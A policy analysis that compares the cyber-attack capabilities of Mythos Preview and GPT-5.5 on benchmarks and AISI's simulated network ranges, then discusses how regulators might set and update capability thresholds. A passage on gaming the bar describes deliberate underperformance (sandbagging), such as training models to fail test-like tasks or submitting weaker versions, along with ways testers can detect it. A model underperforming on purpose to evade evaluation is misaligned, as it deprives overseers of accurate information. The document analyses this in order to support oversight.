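The developers' internal tests are consistent with this result, although neither company tested the other's model. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. The model found credible memory errors and in some cases gained partial control over the program, but it never built a complete exploit. According to OpenAI, the model struggled mainly with judgement about exploits, such as deciding which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something it could control.

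Anthropic tested whether its models could build exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's process sandbox and some other defences. It gave each model crashes from 50 categories and five attempts at each category. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit only one, and unreliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes in the main test relied on the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts provided much less evidence than 250 independent ones would have. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

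The table leaves out the ExploitGym scores given earlier, 17.5 per cent for Mythos Preview and 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI may have allowed GPT-5.5 more than the two hours that Mythos Preview had. The scores seem to contradict the other results, and an official who copied them from the companies' announcements would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 above Mythos Preview on exploits.

On its Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI put the April version of Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). This favours Mythos Preview, but much of the model's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges, so the index isn't independent of those results.

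### The two ranges

The attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It relies on common weaknesses, such as unpatched software, badly configured machines and reused passwords. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

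AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The early Mythos Preview failed to finish it. Because the model got stuck in the section of ordinary office computers, AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was weak at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No other model had finished Cooling Tower at that point. GPT-5.5 has three different published counts for The Last Ones. The table shows what each would imply compared with Mythos Preview's 6 of 10.

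| Source | GPT-5.5's completed runs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | 0.06 |
| Axios, citing AISI's announcement of 30 April | 2 of 10 | 0.17 |
| AISI's later post | 3 of 10 | 0.37 |

AISI does not explain in the later post why the count rose. It may have tested another version of GPT-5.5 or repeated the runs. The best figure to use is 3, because it is the most recent and comes directly from the organisation that ran the tests.

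The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. With 6 successes for one model and 3 for the other, 9 of the 20 runs succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 9 successes among 20 runs. Mythos Preview gets 6 or more successes in 31,060 of these, and GPT-5.5 does in another 31,060. The total, 62,120, is 37 per cent of the possibilities, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such experiments.

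Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, and none of the three counts meets that standard. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the models are equal. With 6 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, and with 3 in 10, anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

The number of runs needed for each model depends on the two true success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average, *p̄*. For a significance level of 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it is approximately:

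*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the true rates are 60 and 30 per cent, the average is 45 per cent and *n* is about 42. Fisher's test is slightly stricter and would need nearly 50. With 10 runs each, the formula gives about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

AISI could probably have afforded the extra runs. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, wrote that Anthropic expected to charge five times its Opus price for Mythos Preview, which would put Mythos Preview at about $25 per million input tokens. At 100 million tokens per run, 42 runs would cost roughly $105,000 if nearly all the tokens were input.

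The 3 to 0 result on Cooling Tower adds some evidence. Its p-value is 0.21 by itself, but Mythos Preview did better on both ranges. An exact test that combines the ranges, comparing the models only within each one, gives a p-value of about 0.07. A real lead for Mythos Preview is therefore fairly likely but not established.

Counting only completed attacks also ignores partial progress, because a model that stops at step 31 gets the same result as one that never starts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 reached step 28 of The Last Ones in its best attempt, so Mythos Preview's first complete run was a smaller advance than it seemed. The average number of steps completed is a better guide, and AISI reports 22 for the early Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

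The uncertainty about the ranking matters much less for a fixed bar. If the bar is the ability to take over a small, badly defended network without human help, one success is enough to meet it. All three counts for GPT-5.5 include at least one success. AISI drew a similar but more cautious conclusion from the first result, saying it "may indicate" this capability once an attacker already has access.

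### Reports from the field

Epoch AI also counted the high-severity and critical software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had published. The number was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, just after these organisations began using Mythos Preview.

An increase of 262 per cent means organisations published about 3.6 times as many flaws. But Anthropic had also offered participants up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. If organisations searched four times as hard, the same rise might have occurred with a model no better than its predecessors. The count also doesn't distinguish between the two models, because it records when organisations published flaws, not which model found them.

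Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, both saw it combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. These participants had received free credits from Anthropic, and Palo Alto Networks' most impressive claim, that a year's worth of penetration testing was done in under three weeks, also covered models from OpenAI.

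The results were less dramatic for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where Mythos Preview reported one real flaw of low severity and four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he writes that AI-written bug reports went from poor to good around March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

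Epoch AI concludes from the curl result that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. This is plausible, but several of those tools had already searched curl, one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, so there may have been hardly anything left to find. A penetration tester reviewing the evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* calls the result real but not decisive, since Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks had the opposite experience. Fort's study of small models is similarly limited as evidence on this question, because he had already isolated the faulty code for them.

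XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, ran a more controlled comparison. It restored vulnerable versions of open-source web applications and gave each model up to 80 actions, such as running a script, to exploit a known flaw. A model passed only if XBOW's system confirmed that its attack worked. Ziegler, who works at XBOW, reported that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Three weeks later, *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, by his colleague Ford (2026), reported 44 per cent fewer misses for GPT-5.5. If XBOW used the same tasks and settings both times, then for every 100 flaws Opus 4.6 missed, Mythos Preview would miss 58 and GPT-5.5 would miss 56.

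The models' ranking depends on how XBOW limits them. When both were allowed the same number of actions, Ziegler found that Mythos Preview had a modest lead over GPT-5.5. With the same number of output tokens, its lead was much clearer. After he accounted for estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and he thought customers would often do better to run GPT-5.5 for longer. An attacker with a fixed budget might conclude the same.

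XBOW has a commercial interest in these results. Ford's post announced that XBOW had added GPT-5.5 to its product, and Ziegler's post argued that a model needs a system like XBOW's to reach its full potential. Still, Ziegler reported a weakness in the model that Anthropic had invited him to test. He found that it was best at reading source code but weaker at confirming that an attack worked on a live website.

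Uncontrolled reports of this kind can show what a model is capable of. A single confirmed flaw in heavily tested software proves that a model can find one, whatever the budget was. The reports also include practical details that the benchmarks miss, such as how much time maintainers spend on false alarms. But they are poor evidence for ranking the two models, because the organisations had different software, spent different amounts and rarely tried both models on the same code.

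### The verdict on each skill

**Building exploits.** GPT-5.5 did not match the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released in April. The strongest evidence is ExploitBench, and OpenAI's failure to get a complete exploit from GPT-5.5 is consistent with it. A test on new flaws that ran both models in several harnesses, with the same time limit, could have changed this conclusion if GPT-5.5 in its best harness had come close to Mythos Preview.

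The evidence does not clearly show which model is better at finding flaws. Mythos Preview may have produced fewer false alarms than earlier models and was particularly good with source code, but GPT-5.5 was about as successful in XBOW's tests and often cheaper. To find out which is better, a tester could have run both models on 50 programs that neither had examined, spent the same amount on each model per program, and had experts check every reported flaw without knowing which model had found it.

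**Moving through a network.** Mythos Preview was probably better, mainly because only it completed Cooling Tower. AISI could have tested this by running a fixed version of each model about 50 times on The Last Ones. If GPT-5.5 had finished as many runs as Mythos Preview, the case that Mythos Preview was better would have rested on its three successful attacks on Cooling Tower. Neither range had active defenders, so even a clear result would not have shown which model was better at attacking a well-defended network.

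## Setting the line and keeping it current

Whether GPT-5.5 warranted the same restrictions as Mythos Preview depended on both its test results and where officials set the line. They could set it at a fixed score, at the level of a named model, a step above the current best model, or at the level that present defences can't withstand. The same results could put GPT-5.5 above one of these lines and below another.

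### Four ways to place a bar

A fixed score, such as 50 per cent on a particular benchmark, suits duties that developers have to plan for, because a company can run the test during training and see how close its model is to the line. It also suits safeguards such as monitoring, which should depend on what a model can do, regardless of what rivals have released. But someone has to show that 50 per cent corresponds to a real danger, and set a new line when the benchmark saturates. One way to set the new line is to run the same models on both the old benchmark and its replacement. If models that score about 50 per cent on the old one score about 20 per cent on the new one, the new line would be about 20 per cent.

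If a rule names a reference model, officials don't have to translate a score into a level of danger. If they restricted Mythos Preview because of what testers did with it, they have an obvious reason to restrict an equally capable rival. Deciding what counts as equal is hard, as the comparison of GPT-5.5 with two versions of Mythos Preview showed. A workable rule would have to specify the version of the reference model, the skills to compare and the harness to use in testing. The agency would also need lasting access to the reference model, which its developer might otherwise retire.

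A bar one step above the current best model focuses scarce testing capacity on models that can do something new, but it is a poor trigger for safeguards. Suppose a step is 10 points and the best model scores 60, so the bar is 70. Developer A releases a model that scores 72, with tight controls. Officials review it, and the bar rises to 82. Developer B then releases a model that scores 75, with hardly any controls. Nobody reviews it, although it is more capable than developer A's. The Center for American Progress prefers a broader definition, under which frontier models "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. That would cover developer B's model, but not a third model that scored 70.

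A bar best serves its purpose when it is set against present defences, because the damage an exploit can do depends on whether its target has been patched. This kind of bar suits a decision to hold a model back while defenders fix their systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a company lists intolerable outcomes and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" an attack that leads to one. The model is below the bar if attackers can already do the same with other tools.

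Setting the line is difficult because defences differ between a bank and a water utility, and they can change suddenly. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA advised isolating and monitoring any national security systems that agencies could not fix right away, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A discovery like this can weaken many systems at once, so an unchanged model might be below the bar in November and above it in December.

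### How a fixed bar ages

A fixed bar that only one model meets today will soon cover many. AISI estimated in February that the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). If officials set the bar at today's longest horizon, in a year it would cover every new model with a horizon at least 17 per cent as long as the leader's at that time. A bar that officials calibrate to today's defences and never revise would eventually cover almost every new model, including ones that nobody considered advanced.

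A bar tied to a named model becomes outdated in the same way, because the reference model does not improve. A bar set one step above the best available model rises as models improve, so a year later a copy of today's most dangerous model would fall below it.

Officials can change a fixed threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". It expects thresholds, by default, to cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both.

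The number of models above a line is not a good enough reason to raise it, since a model does not become safer when others catch up. Suppose a model can break into 40 out of 100 hospital networks. If ten models can do so a year later, the hospitals are probably in more danger, because more people have access to such a model. But if the hospitals have repaired their systems by then and the same model can break into only 5, officials have a good reason to raise the line.

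Time therefore helps only if defenders use it. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop. Nobody knows how much time they have, but The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports an Anthropic estimate that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within 6 to 24 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every enterprise that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months.

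That may be too optimistic. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen) that defenders often find flaws more easily than they fix them. Consistent patching remains an unsolved problem, especially for open-source projects, school districts and water treatment plants. He adds that the federal government has cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially and will struggle to coordinate a national repair campaign.

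When too many models are above the line, officials can set priorities without declaring any of them safe. They could keep the current line for safeguards, so that the developer of every model above it must continue monitoring for misuse, and use a higher line to choose models for a full government review. They might also lift a restriction because an equally capable open-weight model is already available. If so, they should say why, so that nobody concludes the danger has passed.

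### The cost of a wrong decision

Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, warns that if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, dangerous models will be released without evaluation, and if it is too broad, the reviews will exhaust the few people who can do them. Measurement error causes both kinds of mistake even when the line is in the right place.

Suppose the line is 50 per cent on a benchmark of 51 tasks, with one attempt at each. A score near 50 has a standard error of about 7 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 51) = 0.07). A model whose true score is 45 needs chance to add at least 5 points, or 0.71 standard errors, to reach the line. This happens about 24 per cent of the time, and a model whose true score is 55 will fall short equally often. With four times as many tasks, the standard error would halve and both error rates would fall to about 8 per cent. Repeating the same 51 tasks would help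 less, because part of the error comes from the choice of tasks.

Officials can miss fewer dangerous models by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Let *r* be the harm from missing a dangerous model divided by the harm from a false alarm. To minimise expected harm, officials should flag a model whenever the probability that its true score is above 50 exceeds 1 / (1 + *r*). If a miss is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 10 per cent, which corresponds to a measured score of 41.

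| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Score at which to flag a model | Chance of flagging a model at 45 | Chance of missing a model at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 54.7 | 8% | 48% |
| Equal | 50 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 times | 45.3 | 48% | 8% |
| 9 times | 41 | 72% | 2% |

This calculation assumes that all true scores near the line were equally likely before the test, that missing a model is equally bad however far it is above the line, and that the error is purely random. But a weak harness or a small token budget lowers scores far more often than it raises them, which is a reason to flag models at an even lower score.

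The harm from a false alarm depends on what officials do next. If they only run another week of tests on a flagged model, a false alarm does little harm and the trigger should be low. Officials should want stronger evidence before banning a model's release, because hospitals and software companies may lose a tool for finding their own security flaws.

### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using training compute to select models for closer scrutiny and measured capability to decide when safeguards are needed. It uses estimated risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, to justify the choice of capability line.

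Some industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. In theory they would base decisions on such limits, but they consider today's risk estimates too unreliable. Instead, they recommend using a risk limit to help set the capability line, by mapping the routes from a model's abilities to harm and finding the level of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

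Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals attack hospital networks 1,000 times a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The yearly damage is $100 million. A regulator decides that a new model may add at most another $100 million a year, or 50 more successful attacks. If the attackers use the model in every attack, the capability line is the point at which it raises their success rate to 10 per cent.

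If the model is closed and its safeguards block its use in four out of five attacks, attackers can use it in only 200 attacks, so the line rises to 30 per cent. The line is also sensitive to guesses about the attackers. If they actually attack 3,000 times a year, the line for a model without safeguards falls to 6.7 per cent.

This method requires officials to state their assumptions, so others can challenge them. But nobody has good figures for most of these assumptions, and a company that wants to release a model can choose figures that favor release. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. They also see a danger of excessive caution, because companies setting capability lines have mostly asked whether a model could cause great harm, without asking how likely it is to do so. They therefore want risk estimates to inform the line but not determine it, and argue that regulators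 have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds.

### A staged procedure

Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, when training compute was a better guide to a model's abilities than it is now. A procedure based on their idea therefore needs more than one way to select models:

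1. Officials select a model if its training compute is above a threshold, if it is close to the leading models on a general index, or if its developer built it from a model that is already above the bar.
2. They run a set of automated cyber benchmarks on the selected models, using a strong harness, and drop the ones that are clearly below the line.
3. Experts test the remaining models on real software and defended networks.
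4. Officials compare the results with the bar, decide on safeguards and set a date for the next test.

CAISI has published a ranking that would suit the first stage. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on an aggregate of nine public benchmarks. Only part of that aggregate concerns cybersecurity, so it would suit the second stage poorly, since a gain in mathematics should not count there.

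In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) also regards compute as only "a screen". She would add incident reports, tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for significant post-training changes, and would consider how widely the developer plans to release the model.

Suppose a hypothetical model was pre-trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It is below the EU's compute threshold but close to the leading models on a general index, so officials select it for testing. They then run the 51-task benchmark, where the line is 50 and they flag any score above 41. The model scores 37 in a standard harness and 44 in the strongest one, and its score is still rising at the largest token budget, so officials refer it to the experts.

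The experts apply the line from the hospital example. They turn off the model's safeguards and have it attack a copy of a typical hospital network 30 times while staff watch for intruders. It takes over the network 4 times, a success rate of 13 per cent. At that success rate, the model would add about $167 million a year to the damage if the developer published the parameters, which is over the limit. It would add only about $33 million if it stayed closed and its safeguards worked as assumed.

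However, 30 attempts give a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 4 to 31 per cent. The top of that range is slightly above the 30 per cent line for a closed model. Officials could reasonably oppose an open-weight release for now and accept a closed one if the developer shows that its safeguards block attackers four times in five.

Using several stages saves expert time, but each stage can miss a dangerous model. If the stages catch 90, 95 and 95 per cent of the dangerous models that reach them, together they catch about 81 per cent. The early stages should therefore drop only models that are clearly below the line. An agency could fully test a small random sample of the dropped models to estimate how many dangerous ones it is missing.

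### Secret tests and public lines

President Trump's order makes the NSA's benchmarking process classified, so developers will find it harder to train their models for the tests. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that secrecy also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

Secrecy may give less protection against developers than it seems to. Suppose a developer has its own benchmark that closely tracks the secret one, and knows the line is somewhere within a 32-point range. If officials tell it whether each of five model versions is above the line, the answers could narrow that range to one point (32 / 2^5). Random error would make this less precise, but officials should still limit how often a developer can submit a model.

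Hickok mainly objects that outsiders can't know what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that even the developer may not learn its model's result, because the order has officials share assessments "as appropriate". It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that a company can't avoid the label by declining to take part.

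Civilian testing may also have become less open. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) discusses reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI later released joint results with AISI on Kimi K3, so any such instruction did not end all publication.

The NSA also wants to use the models it will be judging. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Defense One notes that "access" could mean several things, including security testing and use through a company's own service. It also cites reporting by The New York Times that the agency is experimenting with Mythos, partly to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA's hacking experience makes it well qualified to design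 the tests. But the case for an outside check is stronger because its director will decide which models are dangerous while his agency wants the most capable ones for its own work.

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. It admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources.

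These centres could catch technical mistakes, such as a harness that lowers every score. But they would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate them.

De Mooy proposes a public line with secret tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with published limits on encryption strength and computer performance but classified methods of assessment. Developers could then predict, before they finished training a model, whether the government would review it. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, yearly statistics and a fixed time limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.

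Her proposal keeps most of the benefit of secrecy, which comes from hiding the tasks. A published bar such as "takes over a defended hospital network in 10 per cent of attempts" would reveal very little about what the NSA can detect, but developers would know exactly where to stop.

### Gaming the bar

A developer that wants to advertise its model has a reason to train it on the test to raise its score, but one that wants to stay under a capability bar has a reason to keep the score low. To do so, it might train the model to fail tasks that resemble the test, submit a weaker version than the one it plans to sell, or stop reinforcement learning when the model scores 49 in its own testing if the bar is 50.

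Testers can look for hidden ability by giving the model a little extra training on practice tasks. If its score then rises from 30 to 60, the model probably had most of the skill already. Testers should also check that the developer sells the same version they tested.

Stopping just below the line is harder to prevent, because a model with a true score of 49 is below it. Officials could at least find out whether developers are doing it. Suppose 18 models score within 5 points of the line, 15 of them below it and 3 above. If models were equally likely to end up on either side, a split this uneven would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Collecting this many results could take years, because few developers build frontier models.

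A better remedy is to increase a developer's duties in steps, so that the line matters less. Koessler and colleagues describe how the UK nuclear industry does this. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must reduce any risk between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable. If a cyber rule required monitoring at 40 points, outside testing at 50 and limits on access at 60, a developer would gain less by stopping at 49.

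*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to large AI developers instead of particular models. A company could then not escape its general duties by keeping one model slightly below a threshold. But such rules would miss a small company that turned an open-weight model into a good hacking tool. Officials would also still need a test to decide which models a large developer should hold back.

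### Testing released models again

A released model can cross the line after more post-training or with a better harness. Nguyen would include the system around the model in the definition of a covered frontier model, and De Mooy points out that dangerous abilities can also emerge when several models work together.

An agency could regularly retest released models with the best harness available, though it can't test every combination. Running AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks costs about $3,600 per model, so testing 20 models every three months would cost about $290,000 a year, plus salaries. The agency should also retest a model promptly after substantial post-training or a serious incident.

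A developer can still restrict a closed model if a later test shows that it has crossed the line, but for an open-weight model the result is useful only for warning defenders. Officials should therefore leave a larger margin before an open-weight release. If the line is 50 and they expect better harnesses to add 8 points to a model's score within a year, they should treat an open-weight model that scores 42 as having reached the line.

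The US government has gone in the other direction by leaving open-weight models out of its testing programme. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). If he succeeds, the most widely used models could be ones that the NSA's programme never tested before release.
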